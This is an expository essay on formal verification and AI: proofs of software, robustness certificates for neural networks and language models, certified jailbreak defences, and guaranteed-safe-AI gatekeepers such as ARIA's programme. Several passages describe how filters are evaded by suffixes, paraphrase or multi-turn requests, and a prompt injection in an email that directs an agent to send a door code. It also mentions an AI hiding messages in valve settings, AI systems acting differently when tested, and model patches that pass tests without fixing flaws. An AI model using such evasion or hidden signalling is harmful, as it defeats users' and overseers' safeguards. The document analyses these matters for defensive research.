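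The surrounding software can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested a verified compression program with many random inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof had assumed that this code was correct.

Kleppmann is therefore right that an AI model can't easily get an invalid proof past a checker, but users still have to trust the statement, the machine model and the tools. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that AI has changed how much effort it takes to produce a proof but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust one.

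What people must trust can be much shorter than the proof. The definitions behind xv6's main theorem take up about 4,600 lines, in addition to a 21,000-line processor model that other researchers had already written. That is still a lot to read for a kernel of fewer than 7,000 lines.

### Whether AI-written code creates demand for proofs

AI-written code needs checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause.

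AI also makes old errors more dangerous because it can search for the rare ones that Hoare thought customers would hardly ever encounter. Anthropic gives this as a reason to prove that code is free of errors.

A company that needs checks may not demand proofs, since it can also test more or hire reviewers. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people find a bug report easier to judge than a proof. Anyone can reproduce the bug, but a proof's value depends on definitions that few people can read.

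Keles nevertheless thinks the prediction has come true, and cites new start-ups, large projects at Anthropic and DeepMind, and interest from leading software developers. These are signs of attention and investment, but they don't show how many companies rely on proofs in working products. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as expensive enough to be rare in production. The big demonstrations came later, so it's too early to tell whether companies will follow them.

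### Deciding what the software should do

Even if proofs took no effort to write, someone would still have to decide what to prove. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. A model can write a program for either reading and prove it correct, but only the user knows which reading is right.

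A small omission can make a specification almost worthless. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, even though a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

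Vempaty and colleagues built a system that accepts a program only if its proof refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 11% of the verified programs for one set of Rust problems and 15% for another failed hidden tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a verified encoder that worked for only one choice of settings, and a verified routine that mixed up the order of its data when deriving encryption keys.

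A specification may also leave out something everyone takes for granted, such as speed. AxDafny's programs solved 52 competition problems with a proof, but only six of those programs passed the contest's own tests. Another 44 took too long when translated into Python.

The statement can also go wrong during translation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalize a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim no longer applied to anything, which makes it true in formal logic.

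Tolmach and Klaus also warn about models that describe existing software in a formal language. Nearly all the descriptions from leading AI systems had correct syntax, but they matched the real code only about 46% of the time. In one case, Claude mostly reproduced a textbook version of the algorithm instead of describing the program it was given.

Kleppmann conceded in advance that the difficulty would move to the specification. He replied that writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI can help to translate between formal and ordinary language. There is some evidence for this:

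- **Writing specifications.** Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java programs. *SpecAgent* (2026) produces specifications for C programs in about 28 minutes and for about $0.62 each.
- **Testing specifications.** A program can check that a specification accepts known correct results and rejects the same results after small alterations. The empty-list problem came to light this way.
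- **Asking the user.** A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which its candidate programs disagree and asks which result the user wants. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

These methods make mistakes rarer, but they still depend on examples or answers from someone who knows what the software is for. A tool that derives the specification from existing code may copy the code's errors into the specification.

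Engineers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a property that is the same for every program. Rust and the aircraft software analyser Astrée first spread in this way. Anthropic's later proofs that 123 libraries don't crash also needed no separate description of what each library is for, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

### Maintaining and combining proofs

A proof about a program may fail when the program changes. De Millo and colleagues raised this objection in 1979, and it was serious as long as people had to repair the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small edit can shift memory addresses throughout the proof. They updated the kernel 26 times. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions. The longest took about 12 hours because the specification had also changed.

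Galois argues that AI will make proofs plentiful, but that proofs from different projects will still be hard to combine because their definitions are incompatible. It calls for one shared definition for each major programming language and for compilers that come with proofs.

Even within one project, proofs that are correct separately may not combine. Two parts of the xv6 kernel could send text to the screen, and the proof for each part assumed that it had exclusive control of the same device. The researchers found the conflict only when they tried to combine the proofs, and it was a real bug that could lose output.

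AI may also help here. An agent translated the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean with modest supervision, and the Lean version was about half as long. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a standard textbook between the same two languages and proved the translations correct. Projects that verify compiled programs directly also need fewer definitions, since code from every language ends up as machine instructions. These results make Galois' goal look more achievable, but nobody has yet combined independently built proofs into a guarantee for a large commercial system.

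### Finding a proof, stating a property and making it true

A system can lack a proof because nobody has stated the property to prove, because the property is false, or because nobody has found the proof. AI has made proofs much easier to find and helps somewhat with stating properties, but neither a person nor an AI can prove a false property.

When a property of ordinary software turns out to be false, it is often because of a bug that can be fixed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to fix 11 errors in xv6 and its programs before they could finish their proofs, and most needed only a local change to the code. One of the errors made a search command stop reading a file at the first very long line. DeepMind tested its system by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the agents proved that the altered version was insecure.

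An engineer can't fix a neural network's mistake by correcting a faulty line of code. If a small change to a picture makes the network mistake a cat for a dog, the engineer can retrain it, which may change its answers to other pictures and lower its accuracy, or claim a smaller radius, which means the certificate covers only smaller changes.

A better prover could add little to the certification of image classifiers. When Kaulen ran a complete verifier 60,000 times on networks trained for certification, 5% of the checks ran out of time, so perfect proof search could have raised the certified share by at most five percentage points. In the other uncertified cases, either the network misclassified the image or the verifier found a change to the image that altered the network's answer.

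Proof search could help more with networks that resist attacks but are hard to certify. The best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 withstands known attacks on 74% of the pictures, so even a perfect prover could certify correct answers for at most 74% of them.

Programs have always calculated certified models' certificates automatically, so human proof effort was never the main problem. AI-written proofs could still make those programs more trustworthy. For example, Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier handles only simple networks, and AI agents might extend it to larger designs at modest cost. AI could also help invent better training methods, but the recent successes in formal verification are not evidence that it will.

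## Certificates for language models

Researchers developed most robustness certificates for image classifiers, but the most capable AI systems are language models. Nearly all of these use the transformer, a network design that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and repeatedly updates the vectors. The last layer gives a score to every possible next token. Certifying such a model is hard because its central component has no finite Lipschitz constant and because nobody has a good measure of how far apart two texts are.

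### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Attention, the central component, lets each token draw information from the others. The layer transforms the tokens' vectors with weight matrices, then multiplies them together in pairs to get a score for each pair. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the weights change by at most half as much as the scores. The problem is the scores themselves, because computing them multiplies the input by itself. If x rises by 1, x × y rises by y, and y can be any size.

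*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the paper's simplest case, each token is a single number. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10, and all the layer's weights are 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the average of the three values, which is 0. If its value rises to 0.001, it gives slightly more weight to the 10 and less to the −10, and its output rises to about 0.067. The layer has magnified the change about 67 times. If the other two values were 100 and −100, it would magnify the change about 6,700 times.

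*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a language model has a finite set of possible inputs, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) reports that this constant grows with the square root of the text's length. But Kim and colleagues stress that a finite constant may still be far too large to be useful. It is also hard to calculate, because the range of inputs to each layer depends on the weights of all the layers before it.

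### Replacing the scores

Kim and colleagues proposed basing the scores on distance, so that a token gives most weight to tokens with similar vectors. In the example above, the first token would then give almost no weight to the values 10 and −10, and its output would change by about as much as its input. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for distance-based attention grows only with the length of the text, while the bound for standard attention also grows with the size of the token vectors. The distance-based bound requires the layer to use the same weight matrix for both tokens in a pair.

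Replacing a standard transformer with a distance-based one had little effect on accuracy in a small test on predicting text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best standard transformer had an error of 1.017 and the best distance-based one 1.008, although the distance-based one needed 12 layers instead of eight. Standard transformers failed to train with more than ten layers.

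*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced more of the design, to make training more stable rather than to produce certificates. It scaled the vectors to a length of about 1 before multiplying them, which keeps the scores within a fixed range. It also replaced layer normalization, which can magnify small changes for the same reason as batch normalization. A version with 24 million parameters reached 83.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet. However, the bound on its attention layers grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the design limits the weights only at the start of training.

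In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced the limits throughout training by capping, after every step, how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They removed layer normalization and scaled down the attention scores. They also replaced the sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, for the same reason that Massena and colleagues halved such sums.

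This worked well on a small scale. A transformer with about two million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy and had lower error than a larger ordinary model, though the larger model may not have been carefully tuned. The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

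| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 0.7 | 39.4 |
| LipsFormer design | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Enforced bound, strictest cap | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| Enforced bound, looser cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 |
| Enforced bound, loosest cap | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 |

With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, a gap of 10 between the top two scores would certify the model only against changes of up to roughly 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than the computer's rounding errors. The network is probably much less sensitive than the bound suggests. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But a certificate can rely only on a proven bound. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional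 image networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Counting edits instead of measuring distance

Even a small Lipschitz constant would not be enough for text. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but has to change at least one whole character of a word. In Newhouse's models, the vectors of two unrelated tokens can easily be 1.4 apart, so with a Lipschitz bound of 10, replacing one token could still move the output by up to 14.

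Researchers therefore often measure changes to text by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The distance from "cat" to "carts" is 2. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, worked out how much a single edit can change a classifier's scores. Inside the network a text is a list of vectors, so they used a related distance that finds the cheapest way to line up two lists, even if their lengths differ. The rest works like other Lipschitz certificates:

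certified number of edits = score gap / largest change in the gap per edit, rounded down

If the gap is 0.5 and one edit can change it by at most 0.2, no two edits can change the answer. The networks had one convolutional layer and, for most tasks, about 150,000 weights.

| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified for one edit (%) | Certified for two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 74.8 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
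| Sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 69.7 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment of a full film review | 74.6 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Detecting fake news (50 articles) | 98.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

These networks are small enough to test every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of one news article. Testing them all took 29 seconds per article and showed that 62.1% of the articles were classified correctly whatever the edit. The certificate took about a hundredth of a second but covered only 38.8%, so it failed to certify many robust answers. The constraint also lowered accuracy on unedited text. On sentences from film reviews, ordinary training reached 89% accuracy but provided no certificates. Always giving the same answer would have scored 55.7%.

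Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why the method doesn't extend to transformers. Besides the problem with attention, changing one character can change how the tokenizer splits the text, and nobody has bounded that effect. Transformers that read single characters avoid this second problem but do badly on some of these tasks. Other researchers have used bound propagation to certify small transformers, but only against attacks that replace words with synonyms from a fixed list.

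### Deleting tokens and checking the rest

One way to certify a model without analyzing its internals is to delete parts of the text. *RS-Del* (2023), which Huang and others tested on malware detectors, adapts randomized smoothing by deleting tokens at random instead of adding noise.

Suppose the program deletes each token with 90% probability, and a classifier with two possible classes assigns 99% of the shortened copies to the same class. If an attacker makes six edits, all the edited tokens disappear from 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the copies. The edits can change the classification of only the other 47%, so the winning class keeps at least 52%. With seven edits, its guaranteed share falls below half. The certified radius is therefore six edits, but a 20-word prompt would have only two words left on average. Certifying more edits requires deleting even more of the text.

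*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applies systematic deletion to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks add apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request. The method, erase-and-check, removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit, and runs a safety filter on each version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one version is exactly the original request, so the method blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that request.

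With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to block 92% of a set of harmful prompts, whatever 20 tokens an attacker appended. It also let through 97% of harmless prompts, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect certificate. With a smaller filter trained for the task, the method certified all 120 harmful test prompts.

If the attacker can scatter the added tokens throughout the prompt, the program has to try every combination of deletions. A prompt of 20 tokens with up to six deletions requires about 60,000 checks. Even with the smaller filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for two. The certificate also covers only additions, so it does not apply if an attacker replaces a word.

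### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

SmoothLLM, an early defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change and doesn't drop to zero. The paper assumes instead that the attack fails with at least a stated probability, which it estimates from two known types of attack. The certificate becomes more accurate but loses its main advantage over testing, because a new type of attack may not follow the same pattern.

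Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, returned to random deletion and trained Llama-3 to cope with incomplete prompts. Their certificate covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens in the prompt outside the fixed instructions. In tests, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests by the paper's measure. The 1.2% has not been proved to be an upper limit. Each answer requires running the model on many shortened versions of the prompt.

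Other recent certificates are about averages. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies an upper limit on the share of attacks missed by a language model that screens prompts. Such limits come from ordinary statistics. For example, if a guardrail misses none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of attacks of the same kind. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail or attacks unlike those in the sample, and the paper recommends using it as one layer of defence among several.

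*C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a limit on the expected risk of a model's output, but it measures that risk with a fixed guardrail model. If the guardrail misses a dangerous answer, that answer adds nothing to the measured risk. Kumar's certificate has the same weakness because it inherits every mistake its filter makes.

### One request in four forms

Suppose a filter blocks the request "Tell me how to pick the lock on my neighbour's door", and a certificate guarantees that the filter will still block it after any combination of up to three word edits. An attacker who adds three nonsense words or misspells "lock" will fail.

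The attacker could instead ask, "What opens a pin tumbler cylinder without its key?" This shares no words with the original, so it is 11 edits away. The harmless request "Tell me how to bake a loaf of bread at home" is seven edits away. A filter with a certificate large enough to cover the paraphrase would therefore have to block the bread request too. A better proof can't solve this, because edit distance does not measure meaning. Mangal and colleagues write more generally that "semantic similarity cannot be formalized."

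Researchers can list paraphrases and check each one. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 209 questions, and three other models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. A certificate based on such a list doesn't cover paraphrases outside it.

The attacker could also spread the request over a conversation, asking first how such locks work, then which tools move the pins, and finally how hard to turn. The filter may be right to allow each question on its own, and a certificate for each message would only confirm those decisions. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to combine bounds across turns, but someone still has to define when a series of harmless questions becomes harmful.

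When an agent uses tools, the attacker may be someone other than the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the front-door code to a stranger. A certificate for the user's request still holds because nobody has edited the request, but the agent may follow the email's instruction anyway. Harm can also depend on facts that appear nowhere in the text. For example, a command to delete a folder is harmless only if the folder has a backup.

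### Proofs about a model's internals

Some researchers try to prove how well a model performs across all its inputs by analysing how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies single-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This is impossible for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

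A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. These transformers give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that received the most. A program can check the two steps separately and calculate a minimum accuracy for the model without trying every input. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, although more faithful explanations improved the guarantee.

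Explanations are never exact, and the small leftover errors follow no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues saw this as a central obstacle to longer chains of reasoning. Much the same problem makes products of Lipschitz constants so loose.

*BlockCert* (2025) applies a related idea to parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces blocks of the network with simpler extracted versions, measures each version's error and uses a machine-checked theorem to bound the total. If 20 blocks each have an error of 0.01 and none magnifies a change, the total error is at most 0.2. If each block could double a change, the bound would be over 10,000. *BlockCert* can't prove that real blocks don't magnify changes, so it assumes this. It also measures the errors on a sample of prompts,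 so the bound for TinyLlama is partly empirical.

### The distance from a proof that a system is harmless

The largest transformer in Newhouse's experiments had 145 million parameters, and getting a useful bound reduced its accuracy by nearly half. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model with about 7,000 times as many parameters. Certificates exist for larger models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they treat the model as a black box, and their guarantees are based on the number of changed tokens.

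More computing power could reduce the difference in size, but the proofs would still cover only the stability of an answer, the verdict of a filter, the average behaviour on a sample, or accuracy on a task with a known right answer. To prove that a system will not cause harm, researchers would need a definition of harm that applies to consequences as well as text. They would also need assumptions about the people, software and machines the system can affect, and a proof that covers everything it might read or do. No certificate for a language model has come close to this, which is one reason some researchers would rather prove properties of the whole system around the model.

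## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and what became of them

Even if engineers can't prove that an AI model is safe, they could have a second program check each of the model's proposals before anyone acts on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general framework around this idea. Its 17 authors include Christian Szegedy, first author of the paper that named adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. The paper argues that tests alone can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss a serious failure and the system may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

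### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves a limit on how likely the system is to violate the specification, assuming the world model is right. The world model makes it possible to prove something about the consequences of a network's outputs, whereas the certificates in earlier sections concern only the outputs themselves.

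The world model may return a whole set of probability distributions, because engineers are uncertain in two ways. They may know the odds of an event, such as how often a valve jams. They may also know only that a quantity lies within some range, with no idea which values are likelier. The guarantee has to hold throughout the set:

P(violation within n steps) ≤ p, for every distribution P that the world model allows

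Here p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally choose it by collective deliberation.

Suppose an AI model controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the specification says that the water must never rise above 10 metres. According to the world model, opening the valve to 80% adds 0.4 metres of water a minute, while customers use 0.1 to 0.3 metres a minute, so the level rises by 0.1 to 0.3 metres a minute. The level is now 6 metres, and the AI proposes to keep the valve at 80% for ten minutes. The verifier accepts this plan because the level will end between 7 and 9 metres. It would reject a 20-minute plan because the level could end between 8 and 12 metres, even though the water might stay within the limit.

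The world model also includes a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 per minute that the valve jams. If the verifier treats every jam as a violation, p for the ten-minute plan is 10 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10,000.

That figure depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, it is right for all n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Adding the chance of a wrong model to the proved limit gives:

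real probability of a violation ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is 0.001 per minute, because rain might get into the tank or a sensor might fail. The limit for the ten-minute plan is then about 1%, nearly all of it from doubt about the model. Over a day, the same doubt reduces the guaranteed probability of safety to about 24%. The real tank would probably do far better, but nobody could guarantee that. Someone also has to estimate ε, because no proof can supply it.

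Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. They also rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from simulators that nobody can inspect, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. The verifier scale has eleven levels, and only the top three give strong guarantees. Standard tests and automated searches for failures rank lower.

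The paper's example applications vary just as widely. One is translating code from C to Rust, where the specification is that both programs do the same thing and the new one lacks certain security flaws. Another is a medical system specified to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments. That specification only restates the goal, and most of the work would be turning it into mathematics.

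### How a gatekeeper works

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, calls the checking system a gatekeeper. The AI submits a proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. In the tank example, the proof covers the ten-minute plan. The proof would be just as good even if the AI that wrote the plan were a huge network that nobody understands.

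A gatekeeper can also approve something that lasts longer than a single action, such as software or a small network that controls a machine. Dalrymple planned to adapt large AI models into specialized networks that are easier to verify. The specialized network would then need a proof, but the large model it was adapted from still would not.

Rejecting a plan isn't always safe. A self-driving car can't switch off its controller on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. A backup can also make the proofs easier. Suppose the tank's backup needs two minutes to close the valve, while the water rises by at most 0.4 metres a minute. The backup can then prevent an overflow from any level up to 9.2 metres, so each minute the gatekeeper only has to prove that the next action will leave the level at or below 9.2 metres.

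A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If customers suddenly use less than 0.1 metres a minute, the model is wrong and the backup should take over. The guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true, so the system needs a monitor, though some critics ask why a guaranteed system would need one.

The AI could still misuse its choice among safe plans, for example by encoding a message in the exact valve settings. Supporters of the framework have suggested requiring a proof that each solution is the only one possible. The AI could then communicate only one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so this rule would be hard to apply widely.

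### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Before co-writing the framework, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They want harmful actions to be physically impossible, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept limits on the probability of harm and recommend proof as one part of a wider range of safety research.

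Their plan has three steps:

- AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms, probably with neural networks.
- AI rewrites what they have learned as conventional software that comes with a proof of safety.
- A global standard requires powerful hardware to refuse any program without such a proof.

Secure chips would apply similar rules to drones, laboratories and chip factories. To stop a terrorist from making a virus, for example, the design software, the data centre and the DNA synthesis machine would each run only after receiving a proof of safety.

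Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small demonstration of the second step. Tegmark and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code. They proved in the language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition has a one-line specification and a short algorithm, so this was much easier than extracting what a language model has learned. Tegmark also proposes making AGI illegal unless its developer can give quantitative safety limits, as drug companies must for side effects.

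The argument that proof is the only path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

This is right in principle for a computer with finite memory and a complete description, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't carry over so easily to physical systems, because a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out. If the tank's world model didn't limit the amount of rain, nobody could prove that the tank won't overflow, even though it might never rain enough to make it overflow.

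### Can anyone model the world accurately enough?

Critics of both papers point out that existing proofs cover programs, while the worst dangers from AI involve people, biology and machines. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the landing could still have failed for physical reasons. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of more complex cells, and nobody could measure all of their states to start a simulation.

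Defenders reply that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is cautious. The tank's model doesn't predict how much water customers will use, but the proof works because actual use lies within the stated range. A cautious test for viruses might check only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would require far less than simulating a body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies and miss dangers that don't depend on entering cells.

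If the ranges must be very wide to be safe, they permit almost any outcome and the verifier rejects nearly every plan. Robustness certificates have a similar problem with caution. Nobody has shown that cautious models of a hospital or an economy would be narrow enough to be useful. Supporters accept that the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids, but is poorly suited to open-ended conversation.

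Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would need an accurate picture of the world to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, so people should be able to build accurate enough models too. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a safety proof has to rule out every plan that would cause harm.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI finally reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that writing a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, even if it doesn't provide a guarantee.

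### Does the difficulty only move elsewhere?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that around a million programmers use to test their software. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) supports formal verification as one safety method among several but objects to three claims about it.

The first objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools, and that proofs which ignore rounding errors don't apply to the real model. The results on complete verification and on language models support this. But the objection doesn't apply to gatekeepers, because they leave the large model unverified.

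Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is to the framework itself. Even after proving that a system is safe relative to a world model, a developer still has to convince others that the model matches reality. In Hatfield-Dodds's words, "you've just moved it around a bit." Developers might do better to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The tank example supports this, since almost all the remaining risk came from ε. But moving the difficulty can still help. Experts can read and dispute a world model, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network. A specification for the whole system can also be simpler than one for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision mathematically, but nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

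Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become harder to write as a system's task becomes more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a powerful AI may find plans that satisfy the substitute and still cause harm. Dalrymple's plan limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. The developer still needs a definition of injury and a model that can predict what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

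DNA synthesis shows how much the difficulty of a proof depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Supporters have since described a much simpler arrangement, in which the machine makes only sequences on a list kept by a biosafety board. Engineers would then have to prove only that nobody can bypass the list, and the board would still judge which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues' paper includes both kinds of specification. In one passage, the machine merely can't make certain known pathogens, while in another, an AI verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is convincing against the second specification but mostly doesn't apply to the first.

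Even for a simple machine, a proof about the design applies to a device only if the device matches that design. A buyer who has checked the proof can't easily confirm that it does. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI propose cryptographic signatures and tamper-proof chips, which would also need inspection.

Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is about competition. Some researchers would replace general-purpose AI with verified software and limited tools. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and points out that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. Omohundro and Tegmark's solution is hardware that will not run unproved programs, but this works only if nearly every manufacturer and government cooperates.

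### ARIA's original programme

The largest attempt to build a gatekeeper came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the framework. Dalrymple planned three areas of work, each meant to address a common doubt.

| Area | Doubt | Planned answer |
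|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts in a field can write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification won't be competitive | A trained controller that has proved limits and outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
| Applications | Nobody will use such systems | An organization that runs one in daily operation |

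Balancing an electricity grid was one possible application. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understood, where small measurement errors would not ruin the predictions and where an existing controller would allow a fair comparison. A successful demonstration had to be in a field where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds.

Dalrymple also hoped to change how governments and companies compete over AI. The plan estimates the conditions under which they would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would need to believe that such systems could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years and would, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. These thresholds come from a simplified game-theoretic model, so they illustrate the argument more than they predict behaviour.

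### The change of direction

In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited applications to run the machine-learning area, which had a budget of £18 million. ARIA announced its cancellation that November, before choosing an organization. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop, so a specialized team had become less valuable. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants.

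ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications such as grids, but let the first-round projects finish. The second round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. A safer alternative reduces the danger less if anyone can also get the unrestricted version.

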